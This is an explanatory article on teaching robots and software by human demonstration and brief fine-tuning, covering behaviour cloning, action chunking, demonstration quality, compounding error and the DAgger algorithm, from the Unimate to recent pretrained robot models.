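# Automating tasks by human demonstration and brief fine-tuning: how it works and where it stops working

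## What it means to teach a machine by showing it

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a machine a new skill by carrying out the task in front of it or steering the machine through the task, and the machine builds its behaviour from the recording. Roboticists also call this programming by demonstration or imitation learning. Calinon (2019) explains in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* that the aim is to make programming accessible to novices through an interface they already know, because people pass skills to one another in the same way. The idea is as old as the industrial robot, but engineers now often start from a large neural network that has already had long general training, so a handful of examples and a short burst of further training can be enough for a new task.

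### Program, score or example

Suppose a robot has to fold a towel. Its owner can write a program for folding, or define a score for the quality of a fold and let the robot search for motions that raise it. The owner can also show the robot examples of folding.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included the roboticist Pieter Abbeel wrote the program. Its vision procedure found the points to grasp from geometric cues alone, so changes in colour and texture did not affect it, and the robot succeeded in all 50 trials with towels it had not handled before, according to *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels (w/ Video)* (2010). The robot could take five minutes to identify one corner, and then it repeated the whole process for the second, according to the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011). A later method for laundry used a built-in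 model of how cloth hangs and needed only two things from the images: the lowest point of the article when one gripper held it up and its outline when two did. People had to work all of this out and write it down, and little of it would help the same robot load a dishwasher.

In reinforcement learning, the machine tries different actions, and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The owner no longer has to know how to fold a towel, but does have to define a score that captures what folding is for. A score for taking up little space on the shelf would also reward crushing the towel into a ball. Finding a good behaviour is also hard, because nearly everything an untrained robot might do to a towel scores nothing. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) gives making this search easier as the first reason for using demonstrations, since the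 robot can start close to a solution by following a good example and use a bad one to rule out some of the possibilities.

An operator demonstrates the task by steering the robot's arms through a fold, perhaps fifty times, while the system records the camera images and joint movements, so nobody has to write a definition of a corner. This suits cloth because, as the humanoid-robot company Figure points out in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, cloth has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grasp. Figure used the same model to fold towels that it had used to turn packages around in a warehouse setting.

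A firm that wants to automate its invoice filing has the same choice. It can write rules (if the sender is this supplier, use that folder), reward software for every invoice an auditor later finds in the right place, or have a clerk file twenty invoices while a program records the screen, clicks and typing.

Teaching by showing is appealing mainly because people can often do things they cannot put into rules. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, the robotics company Generalist AI gives the example of two Lego bricks. It is far easier to show exactly how to seat one on the other than to describe it. Similarly, the clerk can tell a payment reminder from a new invoice at a glance but would struggle to list the features that distinguish them. But showing can also take a lot of work. Figure writes in *Helix* that, before its own system, teaching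 a robot a single new behaviour took either hours of programming by a PhD-level expert or thousands of demonstrations. Pretraining is an attempt to reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

### The parts of the method

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. π(a | o) is the probability that the policy π assigns to action a after observation o. For the towel, o might be camera images and joint angles, and a might be the next position for each arm. For the invoice, o is a screenshot and a is a click or some text. Many robot policies predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation.

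A demonstration is then a sequence of pairs, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T), which records what the demonstrator perceived and did at each of T moments. Even a ten-second fold contains a thousand actions at a hundred actions a second. Imitation learning is any method that trains a policy from such recordings. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict the demonstrator's next action.

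*Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes using a policy from training it. During use, new observations can change what a robot does next, but its weights stay the same. A robot that drops a corner of the towel may see this and pick the corner up again, but it will be no better tomorrow unless someone later trains it on the episode or it keeps a record in a separate memory.

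Pretraining is the long, general training that comes before any particular task. A language model gets it from an enormous body of text. GEN-1.5, Generalist AI's robot model, got it from recordings of activities in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere, over more than eight months. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, and brief fine-tuning uses anything from a few examples to a few thousand. The unit of training is the gradient step. The computer measures the model's error L on a batch of examples, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce it, and moves them all slightly:

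w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights and η for the size of the step.

In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user places an example in the model's input alongside the new case, and the model follows the same pattern. For example, a language model given one invoice with its correct folder, followed by a second invoice, may name the folder for the second.

Generalist AI tested GEN-1.5 with and without fine-tuning on ten short physical tasks, such as working a zipper or opening a jar. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input and no fine-tuning, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps for a new task. On tasks held out from training, the ten steps changed the weights by less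 than 0.15%. The company takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge already present and adds little that is new. The tasks were simple, though, and skills learned from a demonstration in the input were more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

People can also give feedback by taking over the robot's arms when a fold goes wrong, moving a misfiled invoice, or choosing the better of two attempts. Choosing takes less skill than demonstrating, since someone who folds badly can still see which towel looks neater. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, on these choices to score new behaviour, then use the scores for reinforcement learning. This way, the owner who could not write down a good score for folding can get one from people's choices.

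Put together, the usual order of work is this:

1. A developer pretrains a model on broad data, once, at great expense.
2. Someone who knows the job shows it: fifty folds, or twenty invoices with the screen recorded.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model briefly on those recordings, or skips this and places one of them in the model's input.
4. People watch the first attempts and correct them, and the corrections become further training data or train a reward model.
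5. The system goes to work, ideally with someone still checking samples.

Every system trained by imitation meets situations in use that differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The system causes some of this shift itself. If its first fold of a towel is slightly crooked, the towel ends up in a shape that no demonstrator produced, so the policy handles it worse and the next fold is more crooked. Researchers had already noticed this problem, called compounding error, in the 1980s in ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van.

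### From the Unimate to pretrained models

The American inventor George Devol filed a patent in 1954 for a machine that a worker could program by guiding it through its job. It led to the Unimate, the first industrial robot, and General Motors had one in a plant by 1961, the year the patent was issued, according to The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*. Automatic machines of the time mostly relied on specially cut cams, which were economical only for large-volume jobs. *Programmed article transfer* describes teaching the machine to unload a pallet of nine cartons. The operator brings the gripping head over the conveyor, and the machine records the head's position as a code in one slot of a magnetic drum, which then advances to the next slot. The operator moves the head above the first carton, lowers it, and closes the gripper, recording each step, and continues this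 way through the stack. In playback, the machine moves the head until the code for its actual position matches the code on the drum, then goes on to the next slot.

Such a recording contains positions and gripper commands but not their purpose. Replaying it would fail if a stack were a hand's width from its usual place. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, called the technique guiding and said its main limitation was that the programmer could give the robot only one fixed sequence, without loops, conditionals or computation. That was adequate for spot welding, painting and simple handling, and factories extended it to other tasks by using feeders to deliver every part to a known position. Robot programming languages removed the limitation by letting sensor readings change the motion, but they required expertise that the typical factory worker didn't have.

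In MIT's Copy Demo of 1970, a person built a structure out of white blocks, and a robot with a camera built a copy from spare ones. The robot saw only the finished structure, so it had the goal, which Devol's drum lacked, but none of the motions. Hand-written software had to work those out from the camera image. Winston's *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* lists modules for finding lines in the image, keeping the resulting drawing in order, grouping regions into bodies, working out the bodies' positions, sizes and relations to one another, and planning and carrying out the building. Winston doubted that such modules could simply run one after another, because the chance of completing the whole job without an error was small even if each module was very good. Seven modules that are each right nine times in ten will all be right less than half the time. His group therefore let modules flag problems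 in each other's output and request a review. In *What's What*, Winston calls the system "occasionally capable of more or less routine copy efforts".

Billard and colleagues recount that robotics researchers in the 1980s tried to move beyond exact replay by dividing each demonstration into subgoals and turning these into if-then rules over relations such as "in contact" or "close-to". A programmer still had to define how near counted as "close-to". At about the same time, Halbert's *SmallStar* applied teaching by demonstration to office software. A user of his simulated Xerox desktop pressed a button, did a task once, and got a program that could repeat it. Halbert found that the recording lacked the user's reasons. If someone deletes A.BAS and A1.BAS but keeps LETTER.TXT, the rule may have been "everything ending in .BAS" or "everything beginning with A", and the recording doesn't show which.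 Similarly, the clerk may drag the invoice to a folder named March because of the invoice date, the payment date, or the current month. Halbert left these choices to the user instead of having the program infer them. SmallStar recorded a default description, normally the object's name, and the user corrected it afterwards and added any loops or conditions by editing.

The other answer was to collect several demonstrations under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays constant as the task. Machine learning turned this into a statistical procedure, and the field then moved from copying movements to generalising across them. More examples rule out some readings of the task but may still leave more than one, as Halbert had already objected. Pretraining adds many expectations about which reading is likely, learned from data unrelated to the particular clerk. Programmers used to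 supply those expectations by hand, as rules about bricks or a threshold for "close-to".

### Copying, going beyond the training, and acting unasked

When people say a machine can learn a job by watching, they may mean any of three abilities, and evidence that it has one is weak evidence that it has the others.

Devol's machine could copy a task within the limits of its memory drum. For a modern policy, the ability to copy is measured by how often it completes the demonstrated task with towels or invoices that differ somewhat from those in the recordings.

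A model can attempt a task without task-specific training, which is training on data collected for that task, in several ways. When GEN-1.5 is given one demonstration in its input, it has had no training on the task, but someone has shown it the task. A further step is for a model to do something nobody showed it. In one of Generalist AI's tests, a model fine-tuned on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush was given a dustpan instead, and it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The company knows of no example in its data of a dustpan being used that way.

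Initiative means starting an action that nobody requested at that moment, and it takes surprisingly little skill. In the early 1990s, Cypher's *Eager* described a program that ran constantly on a Macintosh and looked for repetition in the user's actions. When it found a loop, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green what it predicted the user would select next. It finished the job only if the user clicked the icon. Eager could handle only simple loops, yet all seven people in Cypher's first trial were uncomfortable when it took over. He responded by having it save a copy of whatever it was about to change and by adding a mode that paused for approval before each action.

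GEN-1.5 is far more capable than Eager, but more passive in that a person chooses the demonstration that starts it. This distinction is not absolute, since some of the models that Generalist AI had fine-tuned only to put one block into one bowl went on to sort blocks by colour.

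## Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator by training a model to predict their next action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a model, choosing a loss function (a measure of how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones), and adjusting the model's weights to reduce the loss.

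### From recordings to a policy

A robot's training data must contain actions that the robot can carry out. Teleoperation supplies them directly. Often the operator moves a leader arm, and a second arm with matching joints follows it while the system stores the commands and camera images. A person can also record actions without a robot by doing the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera at its wrist. Software then works out how the gripper moved. This makes it easy to record in many rooms, but the tracking can fail where surfaces have little texture. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, could use about 90% of the demonstrations they collected this way. An ordinary video of someone folding a towel contains no recorded actions, so learning from it requires other methods.

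The model has to be flexible enough to capture what the demonstrator does, but not so flexible that it memorises the incidental details of each recording. The choice of inputs also matters. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (the robomimic study), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave some simulated robots extra readings of their own joints and gripper speed. Among policies that already received exact object positions, success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They suspect that the networks relied on details the task did not require.

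The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(w) = −E₍ₒ,ₐ₎∼D [ log π_w(a | o) ]

D is the set of recorded pairs, and E is the average over pairs (o, a) drawn from it. π_w is the policy with weights w, and π_w(a | o) is the probability it gives to the action the demonstrator took. The logarithm and minus sign turn this probability into a penalty, which is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the clerk dragged an invoice to the March folder, the penalty is about 0.1 when the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gave a probability of 0.01. In their version of the formula, Gao and colleagues replace o with the history of observations and add the task, which could be a written instruction.

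For continuous actions, such as the speed of a wheel or the position of an arm, developers often use squared error instead. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that move among pedestrians, gives both versions. If the policy's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the negative log-likelihood is the same as minimising the squared distance between the centre of the curve and the recorded action.

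To run the trained policy, the developer feeds it the current observation, the machine carries out the action the policy outputs, and the cycle repeats with a new observation.

The loss does not measure whether the towel ends up folded. In most supervised learning, a developer can save several versions of a network during training and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. In the robomimic study, the version chosen this way was 50% to 100% worse than the best one available, according to the Stanford AI Lab's summary. Lin and colleagues also found that prediction error on held-out recordings often failed to track performance on real robots, so they had testers score each attempt. In practice, someone has to try the saved versions on the task itself, which is slow and can break things.

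### When demonstrators disagree

People do the same job in different ways. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation*, give the example of an obstacle in front of the gripper, which some demonstrators pass on the left and others on the right. Call steering left −1, steering right +1 and going straight ahead 0, and suppose that the demonstrators split evenly. A policy that must output a single number x then has an average squared error of

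½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

which is smallest at x = 0. The policy averages two good actions and drives into the obstacle. Collecting more demonstrations does not help if they split the same way.

Absolute error partly solves the problem, because it favours the median of the recorded actions over the mean. If 60% of the demonstrators went right, the median is +1, which is safe, while the mean is 0.2, which probably still hits the obstacle. With an even split, though, every value from −1 to +1 has the same absolute error, so training doesn't keep x away from 0. Most actions also have several dimensions, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a motion that no demonstrator made.

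The policy fails because it must give a single answer. A policy that can assign a probability of 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right reaches a log-likelihood loss of 0.69, the lowest possible for these recordings, and then picks one side. Tasks in office software often avoid the problem because they involve choosing among separate options, so a network that chooses among folders cannot average March and May into April.

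For continuous actions, the developer has to build this ability in. One way is to divide the range of each action into bins and treat the bins like folders, which introduces some rounding. Another is to predict a mixture of several bell curves, here with one centred on each side of the obstacle. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes this mixture as a frequent choice for robot arms. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success rates fell for models trained on recordings from several operators. The largest drop, 58% in relative terms, was on a simulated task in which two arms hand over a hammer.

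Diffusion and flow-matching policies can represent several valid actions without a fixed number of curves. They start from random numbers and refine them into an action. To train a flow-matching policy, the computer takes a recorded action a, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and blends the two:

a_σ = σε + (1 − σ)a

At σ = 1 the blend is pure noise, and at σ = 0 it is the recorded action. The network receives the blend, the value of σ and the observation, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the action to the noise. To generate an action, the policy starts from fresh noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps (ten in the robot model π₀) until σ reaches 0.

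The obstacle example shows why this method does not produce the average action. At each step, a perfectly trained network moves the draft action towards the average of the recorded actions that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each is. When the draft is pure noise, left (−1) and right (+1) are equally likely, so the average is 0 and a draft that starts at 0.5 moves towards 0. As the noise shrinks, a draft to the right of centre becomes far more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the average moves towards +1. Over ten steps, the draft that started at 0.5 falls to 0.35 by the fourth step, then rises to +1. One that starts at −0.5 finishes at −1. About half of all runs therefore pass on each side, and almost none end in the middle.

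Diffusion policies are trained to remove noise in much the same way. Gao and colleagues note that the two families overlap and differ mainly in how they schedule noise, weight errors and draw samples.

How much this matters depends on the task. Gao and colleagues report that Diffusion Policy, the best-known method of this kind, improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 12 tasks. On the simulated LIBERO benchmark, however, plain regression with absolute error did about as well as diffusion. One likely reason is that the observation often determines which action people take. If everyone whose arm starts on the left also passes on the left, regression has no conflicting actions to average.

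### Predicting and executing action chunks

Most of these policies predict actions in chunks. The robot carries out the first K of the H actions in a chunk, where K can be anything from 1 to H, and then the policy predicts again. At 50 actions a second with K = 25, the robot acts for half a second on what it saw at the start. The motor controllers still correct the arm's position during that time, but if the towel slips, the policy cannot respond until its next observation. On the other hand, carrying out more actions per prediction gives mistakes fewer chances to affect later predictions.

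Motion is consistent within a chunk, but a policy that samples afresh for each chunk may start round the left of the obstacle and then switch to the right. Lei and colleagues address this with two networks. A small one always picks the most probable of a few coarse types of movement, and the second fills in the exact motion. On 18 simulated tasks, their method succeeded 72% of the time on average, against 51% for the best earlier methods and 30% for Diffusion Policy. In an older approach, a network scores candidate actions and the policy searches for the best-scoring one. This approach can also represent several valid actions, but it succeeded only 8% of the time, so that ability is not enough by itself. It had done much better on a different task, an insertion with a tolerance of 1 mm, where it reached 83.3% against 6.7% for squared-error regression.

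The robot can also jerk where one chunk ends and the next begins. Lin and colleagues had their policy predict a new chunk at every time step and took a weighted average of the overlapping predictions. This smooths the motion as long as the chunks agree, but if one goes left and the next goes right, averaging them again leads to a collision.

### Good, varied and well-chosen demonstrations

The robomimic study is still a standard reference on how much demonstrators' skill matters. Two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two beginners remotely steered simulated robot arms, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which uses these recordings as a benchmark, reports 174,614 recorded steps in the 900 demonstrations of three of the tasks, or nearly 200 per demonstration.

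The table gives success rates in simulation for two of the tasks, putting a drink can in a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod. The plain policy uses only the current observation, while the other also has a memory of earlier ones. The last row comes from a separate set of recordings by a single experienced operator.

| Demonstrators | Number of demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory |
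|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100 | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate | 100 | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced | 100 | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Beginners and experienced | 200 | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95% | 100% | 79% | 84% |

On the nut task, adding the beginners' demonstrations to the experienced operators' made the plain policy worse and the policy with memory better. This is probably because a person's next action depends partly on what they have just been doing. Someone halfway through correcting a missed grasp acts differently from someone approaching for the first time, even if the camera image is nearly the same. Memory lets the policy distinguish these cases instead of averaging them. Even so, 200 demonstrations from one skilled person worked better than 200 from a mixed group, perhaps partly because the policy had a single style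 to copy. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best version from each training run and gave the policies exact object positions.

Policies trained on a real arm, with 200 demonstrations per task from one operator, lifted a cube in 96.7% of trials, put a can in a bin in 73.3%, and assembled a frame and hung a tool on it in 3.3%. In simulation, policies using camera images succeeded in 100%, 98% and 67.3% of trials on the same tasks. The real trials used the last version of each policy from training, without any tuning for the real robot, so the move to hardware does not account for the whole gap. Removing the wrist camera lowered success on the real can task to 43.3%.

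If someone can score the demonstrations, the developer can discard the worst or give the better actions more weight in the loss, as Gammelli and colleagues describe. Separating good demonstrations from bad automatically has proved difficult. In one robomimic test, an operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that threw it outside. The data included labels showing which attempts had succeeded, but two reinforcement-learning methods designed to learn from such labels succeeded 45% and 6% of the time. The cloning policy with memory, which imitated all the demonstrations, succeeded 70% of the time.

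Lin and colleagues tested whether it is better to repeat a demonstration or to change the scene. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For pouring water and for placing a computer mouse on its pad, they varied the number of objects, rooms and demonstrations in the training data, then tested the policy in new rooms or with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score (Y) fell roughly as a power law, Y = βX^α with α negative, as the number of different rooms, objects or room-and-object pairs (X) increased. Repeating demonstrations with the same pairs had no such steady effect, and with 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, or 50 per pair.

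They turned this into a recipe of 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with a different object in each room. Four people could collect enough demonstrations for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, success rates in new rooms with new objects ranged from 85% to 92.5%. The towel task was a single fold from left to right, which is much easier than folding a pile of laundry.

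The last few per cent seem to require far more data. Lin and colleagues extended the curve for the mouse task and predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of rooms and objects, about 37 times as many as the recipe uses. They extrapolated from six points and did not test the prediction. The recipe also depends on pretraining. The pouring policy scored 0.90 when they fully fine-tuned a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, but 0.03 when they trained the same network from scratch on the demonstrations alone.

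A developer who can collect only a few more demonstrations has to decide what they should show. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, September 2026) starts with a policy trained on 4 to 20 demonstrations, which succeeds roughly half the time. The policy attempts the task, and software finds the moment when each failed attempt began to go wrong. The software groups failures with similar geometry, such as those where the object lay at the same angle, and picks a group that is both large and serious. A language model then writes a request for one demonstration from a particular starting position, and a separate check confirms that the robot can reach it. The expert supplies the demonstration, the policy trains again from scratch, and the cycle repeats until the expert has given 20.

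Khanal and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. It had the highest average success in all ten settings, with one tie, but its mean lead over the best alternative was only 2.8 percentage points. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, with exact positions as input, it raised success from 46.2% to 96.1%, while the best alternative reached 94.1%. The alternatives also took their demonstrations from the policy's own failures, so the lead reflects only the benefit of choosing carefully among those failures. This choice mattered more with fewer demonstrations. In the three settings repeated with different numbers of demonstrations, the average lead was 9.1 points with 10 and 2.8 with 40. Most of the benefit seems to come from the grouping, since success fell by 4.4 points on average when the software simply chose the failure with the highest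 loss.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a person teaching a real robot. The grouping relied on exact positions from the simulator, and a human gave the demonstrations only in a small grid puzzle, while software gave them in the other four tasks. The requested demonstrations also tend to start earlier in the task than ordinary corrections, so a human teacher might spend longer on each one. The study counted demonstrations but did not measure the expert's time.

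## Why small errors grow, and how corrections contain them

ALVINN, the neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, could learn a new road from about five minutes of a person's driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau points out that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording has almost no images of a van that has drifted towards the edge and needs to come back. The network will sometimes drift when it drives, and it has been trained on almost no examples of how to recover.

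Pomerleau generated the missing examples from the ones he had. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were shifted up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it also adjusted the recorded steering direction to bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. A store of 200 images kept the training varied, since a long straight stretch at the end of a drive would otherwise have taught the network always to go straight. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in the training data.

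This works on a road because simple geometry gives both the new image and the right response. No comparable method can produce a picture of a towel after a bad fold, or of a payment form after a wrong click, and the expert's response to it. For most tasks, the examples of recovery have to come from another source.

### How the cost grows with the length of a task

Suppose a task has T steps, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action at any one step with probability ε, measured in situations that the demonstrator produced. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between the clone's performance and the demonstrator's can grow with the square of T.

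The argument is short. Suppose each step costs between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Until its first wrong action, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and its error rate is still ε. The chance of at least one wrong action in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a wrong action there is no guarantee at all, so each remaining step may cost 1, and there are at most T of them. Multiplying the two gives

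J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's.

For example, suppose a policy errs on 0.1% of steps (ε = 0.001) and never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and summing this over all steps gives the expected number of bad steps. If the policy recovers immediately, only the wrong actions themselves count as bad steps.

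| Steps in the task | Chance of any error | Expected bad steps, no recovery | Expected bad steps, immediate recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

If the system can't recover from its mistakes, doubling a task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the accumulated error. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes a thousand steps in 20 seconds, so even a short task can involve that many.

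Real tasks fall between the two columns. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes where a task falls with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert can pick up a slipped towel in a few steps, so u is small however long the task is, but u may be as large as T if the action sends money to the wrong account. The paper proves that a policy's extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u is small. But ε here is the error rate in situations that the policy itself produces, and ordinary demonstrations contain few of those.

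### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed training in rounds, with the learner gradually taking over from the expert. The later paper simplified this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task, and the computer records every situation it gets into.
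3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, and finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3 the policy keeps taking its own actions, however bad, and the expert's answers are used only as training data for the next round. The developer can also let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time in situations that later policies will never encounter.

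Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the steering with a joystick, and a simple linear controller learned from it. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed against anything. Later rounds of DAgger included many examples of Mario stuck this way, each labelled with what the expert would do to get him free.

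The theory promises that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies will have a cost of at most

J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all N rounds together. This depends on several conditions. Some policy of the chosen type must be able to match the expert across all that pooled data, or ε_N will be large. Mistakes must be recoverable, since if u grows with T the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, meaning roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The kart's linear controller had one, but a deep network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its weights. Finally, the figure of uT rounds assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few attempts per round, the number needed in the proof grows with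 the square of uT.

Collecting corrections also takes the expert's time. A lap of the racing game gave about 1,000 steering labels at five a second, so fifteen rounds took the equivalent of 50 minutes of driving. For Mario, each method collected 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, which is practical only when the expert is a program. Steering a kart that does not respond is awkward for a person, and doing the same for a robot arm with seven joints is much harder. With a robot, the early policies also make their mistakes on real equipment.

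In a common variant, human-gated DAgger, the person watches and takes over only when something is going wrong. The recording then shows a real recovery, made with the controls working normally. But someone has to watch constantly, and mistakes they miss produce no corrections. Khanal and colleagues' method of requesting demonstrations for groups of similar failures is also meant to get more out of each hour of the expert's time.

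### When length matters less, and when it matters more

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but longer demonstrations also contain more labelled steps, which should lower it. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs does not have to depend on task length if the total penalty for an attempt stays bounded (cited in Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026, *Learning When to Stop*).

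The simplest case shows why. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the expert's rule is one of M candidate policies. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a demonstration with probability p. It matches n independent demonstrations from beginning to end with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every candidate that matches all n demonstrations has

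p ≤ ln(M/δ) / n

and T does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of attempts, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000. If failing costs 1 and succeeding costs 0, the extra cost is also at most 0.017.

This is encouraging for work such as filing invoices, where each action is a choice between separate options and the software can match the clerk exactly. But longer jobs usually require the software to learn more things, which makes M larger, and people are not perfectly consistent.

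Exact matching is also impossible when actions are continuous, since a predicted arm position is always off by some fraction of a millimetre. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially. Let d be the distance between where the robot is and where the demonstrator would have been, and ε now be the size of the copying error. Suppose that a shift in either the situation or the action shifts the next situation by at most the same amount, and that the policy's output changes by no more than its input does. The old displacement d carries over to the next step, and the action adds an error of up to ε + d, because the policy copies imperfectly and is responding to the wrong position. The new displacement can therefore reach 2d + ε. Starting from d = 0, it can reach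 (2^T − 1)ε after T steps, which is about a million times the copying error after 20 steps.

If the policy instead predicts a chunk of k actions from one observation and the robot carries out all of them, each action may still be wrong by up to ε + d, but d is the displacement at the start of the chunk and does not grow within it. After k steps the displacement is at most (k + 1)d + kε. Over the same 20 steps, two chunks of ten actions multiply the copying error by at most 120. Lazzati and colleagues note that earlier work in control theory, including a 2025 paper by Simchowitz and colleagues, found that chunks can help even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and nothing is hidden from the policy.

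These are worst cases. When the policy outputs a position for the arm to move to, the arm's next position depends mostly on that command and little on its previous position. In that case, the bounds grow with T² for single steps and T²/k for chunks.

The motor controller can make the errors larger or smaller too. In many robot arms it pulls each joint towards the position the policy asks for, like a spring with stiffness α, and resists fast movement with damping β. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses how random errors in the requested position pass through such a joint, and gives the variance of the resulting position error as

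σ²α / 2β

where σ² measures the strength of the policy's errors. Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. A developer who compares two arms by the policy's prediction error alone may therefore choose the worse one. Seo cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues in which soft, heavily damped arms succeeded more often even though their policies had higher validation error. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it describes jitter better than it describes the steady drift that takes a robot away from its training data.

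### An experiment with unlimited demonstrations

When a policy trained on a few hundred human demonstrations fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is too little data or the method. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built OCBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, to separate the two. A script generates the demonstrations at up to 200,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor. The simulated robots act 50 times a second, so at that rate each second of computing produces over an hour of demonstrations. A policy can therefore train without ever seeing the same demonstration twice.

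Earlier scripts produced data that was too easy to copy, often because they pushed the controls to their limits or added random noise to otherwise identical motions. Park and Levine wanted their script to move more like a person. For each demonstration, it picks random points for the phases of the task, such as grasping, lifting and carrying, and joins them with a smooth curve. It varies the speed, the angle of the grasp and the overall strategy, and it sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. OCBench has 28 tasks of five types, including moving blocks, flipping switches and bowling. Most of the experiments gave the policy exact positions instead of camera images, and all used flow-matching policies except those testing an alternative.

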